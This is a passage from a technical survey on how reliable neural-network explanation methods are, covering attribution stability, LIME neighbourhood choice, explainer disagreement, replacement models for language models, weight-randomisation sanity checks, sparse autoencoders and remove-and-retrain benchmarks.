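*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also uses smoothing. It treats a heat map as a labelling of the pixels and guarantees, pixel by pixel, that small changes to the image will not alter the label. The method adds random noise to the input, so this guarantee too applies to a smoothed version of the explanation.

### Training steadier networks

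The alternative is to change the predictor so that its output curves less. Khan and colleagues retrained a small network with a limit on how fast its output could change, and the SHAP explanations of neighbouring points became more similar. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) discusses training that pushes the borders between linear regions away from the training examples, which makes the maps around those examples more stable. *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment* (2019) reports that the Integrated Gradients maps of networks trained with its method stayed largely intact under deliberate manipulation, while those of ordinary networks were easy to change.

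Such training is often slow, because it has to estimate curvature at every step. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, found that a larger learning rate, the size of the steps by which training adjusts the weights, has much the same effect at no extra cost. Large steps tend to carry the weights out of narrow valleys of the error function and leave them in flatter ones. Under some idealised assumptions, they prove that this also lowers the largest curvature with respect to the input. They trained the image network ResNet-50 on a ten-class subset of ImageNet and measured instability by how far the gradient map could turn in the worst case, on a scale from 0 to about 2:

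| ResNet-50 | Accuracy | Instability |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77% | 0.61 |
| Larger learning rate | 83% | 0.10 |
| Explicit penalty during training | 84% | 0.11 |
| Training on worst-case images | 78% | 0.21 |
| Rounded units from the start | 75% | 0.10 |
| Rounded units swapped in after training | 10% | 0.00 |

The explicit penalty took about four times as long as ordinary training. In the last row, the maps are perfectly stable and the network is guessing, which is the price of smoothing in its most extreme form. (Dombrowski and colleagues would use the rounded copy only for the explanation and keep the original for the prediction, but it is the rounded copy that their map describes.)

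These results support the view that the network is largely responsible for the instability. With the same architecture and explainer, changing one training setting made the maps six times steadier and raised accuracy. The higher accuracy suggests that the ordinary learning rate was not well chosen, so the gain over a carefully tuned network may be smaller. The instability score for ordinary training also varied widely, with a spread of 0.5 around the average of 0.61. The networks were all trained from scratch on small image datasets, and nobody yet knows whether the effect holds for large pretrained models.

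The steadying effect of a larger learning rate often does not extend to attention maps, which are used to explain transformers by showing how much weight the network gives to each part of the input. A transformer normally normalises these weights so that they sum to 1. The 2026 paper argues that larger learning rates let the weights concentrate on fewer parts, so a small change in the input can shift them more. Without this normalisation, the larger learning rate steadied the attention maps as well, though the result depended heavily on what replaced it.

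Retraining also doesn't help someone who has to explain a network already in use. For those who can retrain, networks that resist small changes to their inputs generally have steadier maps, but *EvalAttAI* (2023) cautions that a steady map does not show how much the highlighted pixels affect the network's output.

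## Experiments on surrogates fitted around one input

LIME and its relatives fit a simple formula to the predictor's outputs near one input, so their scores depend on what counts as near. Suppose we draw altered records from a Gaussian distribution centred on the applicant at (0.51, 0.50), compute the rating for each one and fit a linear formula by least squares. The coefficients are the same as SmoothGrad's with equal noise, so they depend on the width of the Gaussian:

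| Standard deviation | Income | Credit history | Variation in ratings that the fit explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 84% |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 73% |

Each row is the best linear fit for its own neighbourhood. An applicant who can change a score by only a few thousandths needs the first row, and a lender whose records are off by about 0.1 needs the last. Without a stated width, "a local explanation of this rating" could refer to any row.

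*Regional Explanations* (2026) still lists the choice of width among LIME's main difficulties, especially when there are many features. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) does not assume there is one right level of locality. It proposes letting users vary the region and see how much of the input space a surrogate can cover at a given level of simplicity and accuracy.

### Choosing the neighbourhood

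Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, showed that LIME's default neighbourhood can be too wide to be called local. For tabular data, LIME draws samples from a distribution that covers the whole dataset, whichever input it is explaining, and gives more weight to those near the input. Laugel and colleagues trained a random forest to separate two interlocking crescents of points, then used LIME to explain its predictions at three different points. The forest's decision boundary ran in a different direction near each point, but LIME's three straight lines had similar slopes and roughly followed the boundary's overall direction. LIME's fidelity was also worse in a small circle around each point than in a large one.

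Narrowing the weights helped on most datasets, but moving the samples helped more. Laugel and colleagues searched for the nearest input that the predictor put in the other class, then sampled around it. On a credit dataset, the surrogate's agreement with the predictor near the applicant was 0.67 for standard LIME, 0.70 with narrower weights, and 0.85 with the moved samples. The surrogate then describes the nearest border between the classes. This helps a rejected applicant who wants to know what would change the decision, but not someone who wants to know why the probability is 0.9 rather than 0.8.

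Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, worked out what LIME returns for a linear predictor, where the right answer is known. For tabular data, LIME usually divides each feature into quartiles and records only whether the value in an altered copy $z$ falls in the same quartile as the value in the original input $x$. Garreau and von Luxburg weight each copy by $\exp(-\|z-x\|^2/2\nu^2)$, where the bandwidth $\nu$ sets the size of the neighbourhood.

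Reassuringly, they found that with enough samples the coefficients settle on fixed values, and features that the predictor ignores get a coefficient of zero. Each coefficient is also proportional to the feature's slope, but the constant of proportionality depends on the bandwidth and differs between features. They tested the formula $f(x) = 10x_1 - 10x_2$ with eight further features that have no effect. At a bandwidth of 1, the coefficients of $x_1$ and $x_2$ were about 11.4 and −4.1, although their slopes are equally steep. At a bandwidth of 0.53, the coefficient of $x_2$ was zero.

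A single feature is enough to show why. In this setting the coefficient is the average output of copies inside the original's quartile minus the average output of copies outside it. Take a feature with slope 1 whose values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an input at 0.6, which lies in the quartile from 0 to 0.67. The formula then gives these coefficients:

| Bandwidth | Coefficient |
|---|---|
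| Very large | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 0.88 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 |

With a narrow bandwidth, most of the copies outside the quartile that still carry weight lie just above 0.67, where the output is higher, so being in this quartile does lower the output compared with nearby alternatives. A user who sees −0.25 will probably conclude, wrongly, that raising the feature lowers the output.

This failure depends on measuring distance between the actual values. LIME's standard code for tables measures distance by which features changed quartile, and the bandwidth then has no effect on the coefficients if the predictor is linear and the fit has no penalty term. It still matters for other predictors. In *s-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) switched off the division into quartiles and explained a random forest trained on wine data. Raising the bandwidth from LIME's default of 0.75 to 100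 changed the order of the features. Lowering it to 0.1 made every coefficient zero, because nearly all the weight fell on the original input and a single point contains no information about slopes.

### A good average and a bad centre

Burger tested how well a fidelity score for a whole neighbourhood reflects fidelity at its centre. He trained a small neural network on a similar pair of crescents and randomly picked 50 points to explain from those where the network's probability was between 0.49 and 0.51. Around each point he drew 3,000 Gaussian samples with a standard deviation of 1, fitted a logistic surrogate (a linear formula converted into a probability), and tested it on 4,500 fresh samples.

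He also compared each surrogate with a constant forecast $r$, the network's average probability over the samples used for fitting. The resulting score, Target-Model Skill, is

$$\mathrm{TMS}_\mu(g; r) = 1 - \frac{D_\mu(g,f)}{D_\mu(r,f)},$$

where $D_\mu$ is the mean squared disagreement over the inputs $\mu$. It is 1 for a perfect surrogate and 0 for one no better than the constant.

| Distance from target | Share of test samples | Squared disagreement | Skill |
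|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.580 |
| Over 0.7 | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.795 |
| Whole neighbourhood | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.742 |

Near the target, the disagreement was twice the overall figure, and the surrogate's error was only about a quarter lower than the constant forecast's. At the target itself, the surrogate's probability was off by 0.19 on average. Fitting the surrogates to the network's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no decisions made almost no difference.

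This barely shows in the average because few samples land near the target. For a standard Gaussian in two dimensions, the chance of falling within 0.3 of the centre is $1 - e^{-0.3^2/2}$, or 4.4%. If the error in that inner circle doubled, the overall figure would rise only from 0.054 to 0.058. The problem gets much worse with more features, since in ten dimensions only about 1.5 samples in a billion would fall within 0.3 of the target.

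The experiment doesn't show that surrogates are usually this inaccurate. Every target was on the border between the classes, where a network's probability tends to change fastest. The crescents have a radius of about 1, so a standard deviation of 1 spreads the samples over most of the dataset. A narrower neighbourhood would probably have given a better fit at the centre, but a user who saw only the overall skill of 0.742 would have had no reason to try a narrower one.

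### Altered inputs that could not exist

An explainer that alters inputs may run the predictor on cases that never occur. Burger measured how often this happens with census records listing age, years of education, capital gains, capital losses and weekly working hours. Adding independent Gaussian noise broke a physical constraint in 72.9% of the altered records, usually by making a capital gain or loss negative. Most people have neither, and noise added to two zeros makes at least one of them negative three times out of four. Noise that preserved the correlations between features did no better, at 73.2%. Real records drawn from the 150 nearest neighbours broke no constraints.

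LIME's own sampler did much better on this test. On six features that did not include capital gains or losses, it broke a physical constraint in only 0.2% of records. But a separate check for unusual combinations flagged 36% of its records, compared with 10% of real ones.

Noise that preserves the correlations between features produces fewer unusual combinations of values. In a breast cancer dataset, where the radius and perimeter of cell nuclei are almost perfectly correlated, independent noise put 66% of the altered records in sparsely populated regions, compared with 12% for correlated noise. For radius and texture, which are weakly correlated, both kinds of noise put about 7% there.

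Testing a predictor on strange inputs can be reasonable, for example to see how it handles corrupted data. But when the scores are meant to explain a decision about a loan applicant, such inputs make them partly reflect how the predictor rates people who could not exist, which it was not trained to do sensibly.

Burger also tested how much the sampling affects the explanation. For 250 predictions of a random forest, he fitted LIME's linear surrogate to samples generated in several ways and scored each version on the same real records. The reference version, fitted to complete real records from the applicant's neighbourhood, had a disagreement of 0.0064.

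| Samples used for fitting | Disagreement on real records | Top feature differs from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Second draw of real neighbours | 0.0064 | 8% |
| Numerical features shuffled | 0.0064 | 16% |
| Categorical features shuffled | 0.0066 | 18% |
| All features shuffled | 0.0066 | 20% |
| LIME's own sampler | 0.0172 | 90% |

Shuffling breaks the link between related features, such as occupation and working hours. It changed the coefficients but hardly affected fidelity. A second draw of the same kind changed the top feature 8% of the time, so only changes beyond that rate are due to shuffling. LIME's own sampler changed almost everything and gave a worse fit, but it differs from the others in several ways, including how far its samples spread, so the experiment can't isolate the cause.

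Surrogates for the lender's model can be equally faithful but have different coefficients. If everyone in the neighbourhood has equal scores for income and credit history, then $x_1$, $x_2$ and $\tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2$ all reproduce every rating perfectly. The three surrogates imply different things about which scores matter, and we can't choose between them by testing their fidelity on those people.

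### Running LIME twice

*S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) measured the effect of LIME's random sampling by explaining one prediction of a random forest for breast cancer 100 times, with 1,000 samples per run. Only three features appeared in the top five every time. The paper then tested LIME on a recurrent neural network that predicted sepsis from 600 features (25 hourly measurements over 24 hours of hospital records). For two patients, the average overlap between the top-five lists from repeated runs was 0.26 and 0.18. Overlap here is the number of features two lists share divided by the number that appear in either, so two runs typically had only about two of their top five features in common.

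LIME's settings for images make the problem worse. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) found an overlap below 0.4 between two runs on one photograph, even with 16,384 samples each. LIME switches each patch off with probability one half, so a typical sample is missing half the picture. But its default kernel width of 0.25 puts almost all the weight on samples that are missing very little. For an image with 20 patches, a sample missing one patch has a weight of about $10^{-7}$, and one missing ten has a weight of about $10^{-70}$. Only about one sample in 50,000 is missing at most one patch. The regression therefore has almost no usable data, and the penalty term pulls the coefficients towards zero.

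Tan and colleagues build the weights into the sampling, so that each patch stays on with probability $1/(1+e^{-1/\sigma^2})$ and every sample counts equally. This converges to the same explanation as LIME with far fewer samples. The user still has to choose a sensible width $\sigma$, because at 0.25 almost every sample would be identical to the original picture. Gaudel and colleagues fade patches partially instead of removing them, so that as the neighbourhood shrinks, the scores approach the gradient with respect to the fading instead of zero. Their method doesn't work for text, because words can't be partially faded. It also fails for a random forest, whose output changes in steps, because the gradient is zero at almost every input and explains nothing.

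Zhou and colleagues kept LIME's sampling method and tested whether it had drawn enough samples. LIME often selects features one at a time, adding whichever is most correlated with the part of the output not yet explained. Before each addition, their method runs a statistical test of whether the leading feature is really ahead of the runner-up. If the result is unclear, it estimates how many samples would give a clear one and starts again. With up to 100,000 samples, the top-five overlap for the two sepsis patients rose to 1.0 and 0.78. The method needs an upper limit on the number of samples because no number will separate two features that are equally important.

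Extra samples can add a lot of running time, since LIME spends most of its time querying the predictor, as *BayLIME* (2020) points out. Another remedy is to use only the training data near the input instead of random samples, but *OptiLIME* (2020) warns that this can approximate the predictor badly where training examples are scarce.

How the user divides up the input also greatly affects how stable the explanation is. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* explains the decisions of the image network ResNet-50 on scanned invoices, budgets and forms. The rank correlation between repeated runs was 0.43 with irregular patches from a common algorithm and 0.98 with a plain grid of four by four squares. Even with the grid, the surrogate explained only about half of the variation in the network's output.

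Sampling noise is the easiest of LIME's problems to fix. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) proves that with enough samples, LIME's explanations for tabular data settle around a fixed value for any predictor. That value still depends on the neighbourhood, and a linear surrogate may fit poorly there. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) reports a closer and more stable fit from sampling nearer the input and using a nonlinear surrogate, though a nonlinear formula is harder to read than a list of coefficients.

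### When explainers disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explainers at work. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They minded when methods named different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs, but they did not expect the raw scores to match. One data scientist had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

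Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on tables, text and images. The amount of disagreement varied enormously:

- For a neural network that predicted a reoffending risk score from seven features, the gradient agreed well with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients with gradient times input. Methods from different pairs disagreed strongly.
- For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods placed fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position.
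- For photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 over image patches, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had one of 0.001 over individual pixels.

Sampling noise was probably not the main cause, because they increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much.

In a separate study, 25 participants, about half of them from universities, saw pairs of explanations for the network that predicts reoffending and said which one they would rely on. When they thought the two disagreed, they chose Kernel SHAP most often. Participants often chose a method because it had better theory behind it or was more recent (33%), or because its explanation matched their intuition (32%). Choosing by intuition favors plausible explanations, and Jacovi and Goldberg warned that a plausible explanation is not necessarily faithful to the model.

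According to the paper's summary, 86% of responses about daily work described arbitrary rules of thumb or no way of resolving disagreements. That figure comes from the 14 participants who had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven had personal rules, five had no way of resolving them, and two suggested measuring fidelity or something similar.

Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, as with the lender's model. This can happen even with a linear formula. For $2x_1 + x_2$ at the input (0.1, 0.9), the gradient is (2, 1), which ranks the first feature higher, while Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives (0.2, 0.9), which ranks the second higher.

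Han and colleagues trace such disagreements to the different neighbourhoods their eight methods use. The gradient and SmoothGrad add noise to the input. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input shrink the whole input towards zero. LIME and Kernel SHAP switch features on and off, as does occlusion, which removes one feature at a time. The two pairs of methods that agreed on the reoffending data did so because each pair shares a type of neighbourhood.

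They also proved what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let $\mathcal{G}$ be the set of allowed surrogates, and let

$$d(f,\mathcal{G}) = \min_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\max_{x}\,\ell(f,g,x)$$

be the worst error of the best single surrogate over all inputs, where $\ell$ measures the error at $x$. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is always another in which its worst error is at least $d(f,\mathcal{G})$. The proof finds an input where the surrogate is badly wrong and builds a neighbourhood that contains it.

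For the lender's model with scores between 0 and 1, every linear formula is off by at least 0.25 somewhere. The surrogate $g(x) = x_2$ matches the model exactly around our applicant but gives 1 for somebody with no income and a perfect credit history, whom the lender rates 0. The neighbourhood where an explanation fails may not matter to anyone, so although the theorem rules out an explanation that is best for all purposes, a good one for a stated purpose may still exist.

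Han and colleagues also found that which explainer does best depends on how the test alters the input. They took a network trained to predict life expectancy and altered the features that each method ranked as least important, which should barely change the prediction if the ranking is good. LIME, Kernel SHAP, Integrated Gradients and similar methods did best when they set the features to zero, while the gradient and SmoothGrad did best when they added noise. A benchmark of this kind therefore partly measures whether its designer and the explainer's designer chose the same neighbourhood.

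They advise preferring methods that recover the predictor when it is already simple. For a linear predictor with continuous inputs, the gradient and SmoothGrad return the weights, while the other methods, in their usual form, return each weight multiplied by its input. This check is sensible for someone who wants the weights, but an applicant who wants to know how much income added to the rating needs the product of weight and input.

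Developers can also train the predictor so that explainers agree about it, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes. Users would then not have to choose between conflicting explanations, but agreement would be weaker evidence that the explanations are right, because the training rewards agreement directly.

### Replacement models for language models

A surrogate can also stand in for a network's internal parts. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic did this for language models in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). A language model repeatedly predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. Its layers contain attention, which moves information between positions in the text, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are blocks of units. Single MLP units are hard to interpret because they respond to many unrelated things.

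The researchers trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of the MLP blocks using a large dictionary of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something a person can name. Replacing the blocks with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer language model, the largest replacement model chose the same next token as the original in about half the test cases. The test excluded tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence, so the rate on ordinary text would probably be higher.

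A match rate of one half is too low for explaining individual outputs, so the researchers build a corrected version for each prompt. They run the original on the prompt, copy its attention patterns and normalisation factors, and hold them fixed. They then add an error term at every layer and position, equal to whatever the transcoder got wrong there:

$$e_\ell = y_\ell - \hat{y}_\ell,$$

where $y_\ell$ is the true output of the block at layer $\ell$ and $\hat{y}_\ell$ is the transcoder's version. The corrected model reproduces the original's output on that prompt exactly, and the researchers can trace how active features influence one another and the next token.

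The two models match exactly by construction, so the match is not evidence that they work in the same way. In the lender example, for an applicant at (0.40, 0.60), the surrogate $x_2$ gives 0.60, but the true rating is 0.40. Adding an error term of −0.20 corrects the number, but the surrogate still attributes the rating to credit history even though income limits it.

The researchers acknowledge this, and test their explanations by suppressing or boosting features inside the original model and checking whether its behaviour changes as predicted. This is much better evidence than matching outputs. Each explanation still applies to only one prompt, because attention patterns and error terms differ between prompts. Because the method holds attention fixed, it also doesn't explain why the model attended to one word and not another, which is the interesting part for some prompts. In a companion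 paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), the researchers estimated that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Simplified models that do well on familiar inputs can also fail on new kinds of input. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023). They trained small transformers on tasks such as matching nested brackets, then simplified the models' internal representations by reducing their dimensions or grouping similar ones together. The simplified versions closely matched the originals on inputs like those in training, but less closely on new structures. Sometimes only the original handled the new structures correctly. In other cases the simplified version did better, so someone who studied only that version would have missed the original's mistakes.

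## Tests in which the right answer is known

Faithfulness is harder to measure than fidelity, because nobody has a list of what a large network relies on. Many researchers have settled for showing a few convincing examples. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of about 300 papers that proposed new explainers, one in three of which evaluated the explanations anecdotally.

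Researchers can instead test an explanation method on a case where part of the right answer is known in advance. They can destroy what a network has learned, in which case the explanation should change, or plant a cue that the network must use, in which case the explanation should identify it.

### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers and compared the saliency maps before and after. Replacing the weights erases what a network learned, so a map that shows what it learned should change. They replaced the weights in stages from the output layer back towards the input, using 17 steps for the network Inception v3.

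The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when parts of the network were randomized. The Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps did not, however much of the network was random. Guided Backpropagation computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the backward pass, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the resulting map by the Grad-CAM map.

A second test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" used networks trained to memorise shuffled labels. These networks classified over 95% of the training images correctly but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, so someone checking the map by eye could easily have accepted it.

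Maps of this kind look a lot like the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained network. Adebayo and colleagues show how this can happen in a one-layer network that slides a three-by-three-pixel filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around it are on. This pattern is the same throughout a uniform patch, so the map is flat there, but it changes at an edge, so the edge shows up in the map even if the filter is random.

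The maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input looked much the same after the network's layers were scrambled, and the rank correlation of their absolute values stayed high. But when the signs were kept, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

Multiplying by the input is enough to produce both results. Suppose a fifth of the pixels in a picture of a digit are non-zero. The multiplication then sets the scores of the other four-fifths to exactly zero for every network, trained or not. Even if two networks' scores on the digit itself are unrelated, the absolute values of their maps have a rank correlation of 0.98, because both maps rank the same background pixels lowest. A heat map that shows only brightness therefore mostly shows the user the picture itself. If the signs are kept, the background falls in the middle of both rankings and the correlation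 is 0.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the outcome depended partly on the choice of images. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so the correct map for a trained network may happen to look like the map for a random one. They therefore made pictures with two objects. In one task, each picture combined an image from one group of classes, such as an espresso, with an image from another, such as a baboon, and the label depended only on the first. Both the gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for a network trained to about 77% accuracy on this task, but highlighted both objects for a random network.

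So Guided Backpropagation depends on the weights in some cases, although the evidence for this consists of example maps. It doesn't overturn the original finding that, on ordinary photographs, the method failed to distinguish a trained Inception network from a scrambled one, which is a good reason not to use it to debug such a network.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, attacked the use of the test for ranking methods. One of the usual measures of similarity between two maps $A$ and $B$ contains the factor

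$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. Pure noise has a covariance of zero with anything, so an explainer that returned random maps would get a nearly perfect score. Raw gradients in ReLU networks behave rather like noise, which may be part of why they do so well.

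Scrambling the top of a network also leaves part of its computation unchanged. The lower layers still work, and if they do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them cannot either. Strong activations tend to stay influential. Suppose the activations in one group are at least five times as large as those in another group with the same number of activations. If the random weights give the larger activations a positive total, the smaller ones have at most about a 6% chance of contributing more. In ResNet-34, which has connections that skip over layers, Binder and colleagues scrambled a single layer and found that the class scores before and after were still clearly correlated. A faithful map of that network should stay partly the same, but it would score worse on the test for doing so.

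They also blurred the highest-scoring patches of an image and measured how much the network's output fell. On this test, Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the gradient and Integrated Gradients. The test has its own problems, because the network never trained on images with blurred patches. Still, two reasonable tests ranked the same methods in nearly opposite orders, and at most one of those rankings can reflect how faithful the methods are.

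Binder and colleagues would keep the scrambling test as a yes-or-no check. A map that stays the same when the network's behaviour has changed completely cannot explain that behaviour, though a map that changes may still be entirely wrong. Researchers still use the check this way. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that the maps for its image transformer, HiT, varied widely once all of the network's blocks were random.

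### Interpretable features in untrained language models

The same idea has recently caused trouble for a newer method. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that, like the transcoder in the previous section, has a large dictionary of features with only a few active at a time. It learns to rebuild the activations $x$ of one layer of a language model by adding up the features' directions $d_j$, each multiplied by its activity $z_j$:

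$$x \approx \sum_j z_j d_j.$$

Researchers show a language model the passages that most activate a feature and ask it to describe the feature. They then score the description by how well a model can use it to predict where the feature is active.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. The interpretability scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions scored lower in the smallest. As a control, the researchers gave every word a new random vector each time it appeared, and the scores fell close to chance.

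The control suggests that "interpretable" features can come from regularities in the input. In an untrained model, a given word still starts from the same vector every time, and random layers preserve that regularity. One feature of an untrained model, for example, was active on the word "trainers", which makes it very easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. In the trained model the spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, while features in the random models remained tied to one or a few words. The autoencoders had therefore found something real in the trained model, but the usual score failed to detect it. A high average score alone is no evidence that a feature belongs to anything the model learned.

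In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated synthetic activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, four current types of autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. But three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

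The feature frequencies in this experiment help explain these figures. The most common 9% of features produce nearly 60% of all the activity, so an autoencoder can reconstruct most of it without finding the rest of the features. But when every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while another type of autoencoder recovered 3 out of 3,200 and still accounted for about two-thirds of the variation. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't indicate whether an autoencoder has found the right features. The same applies to the replacement models in the previous section, although Korznikov and colleagues did not test transcoders.

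Another test compared ordinary autoencoders with partly random ones on the language model Gemma-2-2B. The partly random version nearly matched the trained one on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on using a single feature to detect concepts such as sentiment (0.69 against 0.72). It did about as well at editing facts in the model (0.73 against 0.72).

In the version that did best, each direction $d_j$ could move, but only while keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Within the limit, a direction can still turn far enough to reach a similarity of about 0.6 with any target, which leaves plenty of room for learning. When the directions could not move at all, the share of variation explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58 for one type of autoencoder,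 and the editing score for another fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6. The standard scores therefore respond to learning, but much less than people who rely on them would probably assume.

### Removing the top-ranked pixels and retraining

If an attribution correctly identifies which pixels matter, deleting those pixels should lower the network's accuracy. The simple version of this test deletes them from the test images and measures the fall, but any network may do badly on images with many missing pixels. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet images with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, which shows that most of the information was still there but the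 original network couldn't use it.

Their test, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), therefore has four steps:

1. Train a network and compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A bigger fall counts as a better attribution.

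On three collections of photographs, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than picking pixels at random. Ordinary SmoothGrad did no better. Two variants, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random. The first squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and the second takes their variance. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar outcome from a smaller experiment on CIFAR-10, where removing the pixels that Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation or a version of SHAP ranked highest had no effect on accuracy until 70% of the image was gone.

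The test can't show that these methods are worse than guessing. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph carry much the same information, so deleting scattered pixels removes little of it, even if the original network relied on exactly those pixels. The holes may also help the new network. If an attribution marks the outline of a bird, replacing the marked pixels with a flat colour could leave that outline visible.

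Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, measured how much the shape of the deleted area matters. They deleted pixels from bird photographs without looking at any network, either scattered at random or in one random rectangle, and retrained:

| Share of the image deleted | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 66% |
| 50% | 71% | 28% |
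| 90% | 62% | 5% |

Under this test, the random rectangle counts as an excellent explanation. Blurring the maps from real explainers makes the deleted areas more compact, but it can't add information about the network because it uses only the map. It still improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, though often only slightly. Under ROAD, a variant designed to remove some of the test's other flaws, blurring improved the score in 78 of 81. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, so some of those methods' success may be due to the shape of their maps.

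Song and colleagues also illustrate the underlying problem with a small example that has two binary features and a label that always equals the first. Some networks rely on the first feature, and others, which are bad networks, rely on the second. For a bad network, a faithful attribution identifies the second feature. A new network trained after that feature is removed still predicts the label perfectly from the first, so the faithful attribution gets the worst possible score. An attribution that identifies the first feature for every network gets the best possible score, even though it contains no information about any of them.

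ROAR thus measures whether the top-ranked pixels hold information about the label that is missing from the rest of the image. A high score means that they do, but it doesn't show whether the original predictor used that information. A low score may only mean that other pixels held the same information. The test also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues built 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on most of the variants they compared. Retraining on that scale would be infeasible for a large language model.

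### Planted cues

A more direct approach is to control what the network can learn. We can give a set of photographs random labels, so that nothing in them predicts the label, and then add a small coloured square to every picture in one class. A network that does better than chance on new pictures must be using the square. If a picture has the square and an attribution gives most of the credit for the prediction to the sky, the attribution is wrong.

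In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) modified datasets so that the right answers were known. They tested saliency maps, attention, and rationales, which are extracts from a text given as grounds for a prediction. They found several deficiencies and recommended that developers test new methods against known answers before deployment. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang (2019) used a dataset that guarantees only that a feature matters more to one network than to another, a difference that a good attribution should reflect. Some widely used methods were more likely than others to overstate a feature's importance.

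Failing this test is strong evidence against an explainer, because the case is easy. Passing is weaker evidence in its favour, because a network that depends on one coloured square is much simpler than one that combines thousands of weak cues. Even in this easy case, it isn't obvious which pixels should get the credit when a picture lacks the square and the network relies on its absence.

A test is also too easy if the person reading the map knows what the researcher planted. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and different co-authors trained networks to rely on artificial cues and asked whether explanations would reveal the cue to a user who did not already suspect it. The methods they tested were ineffective, especially for cues that are hard to see, such as a slight blur of the background. Some attributions also suggested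 that a network relied on a cue when it did not.

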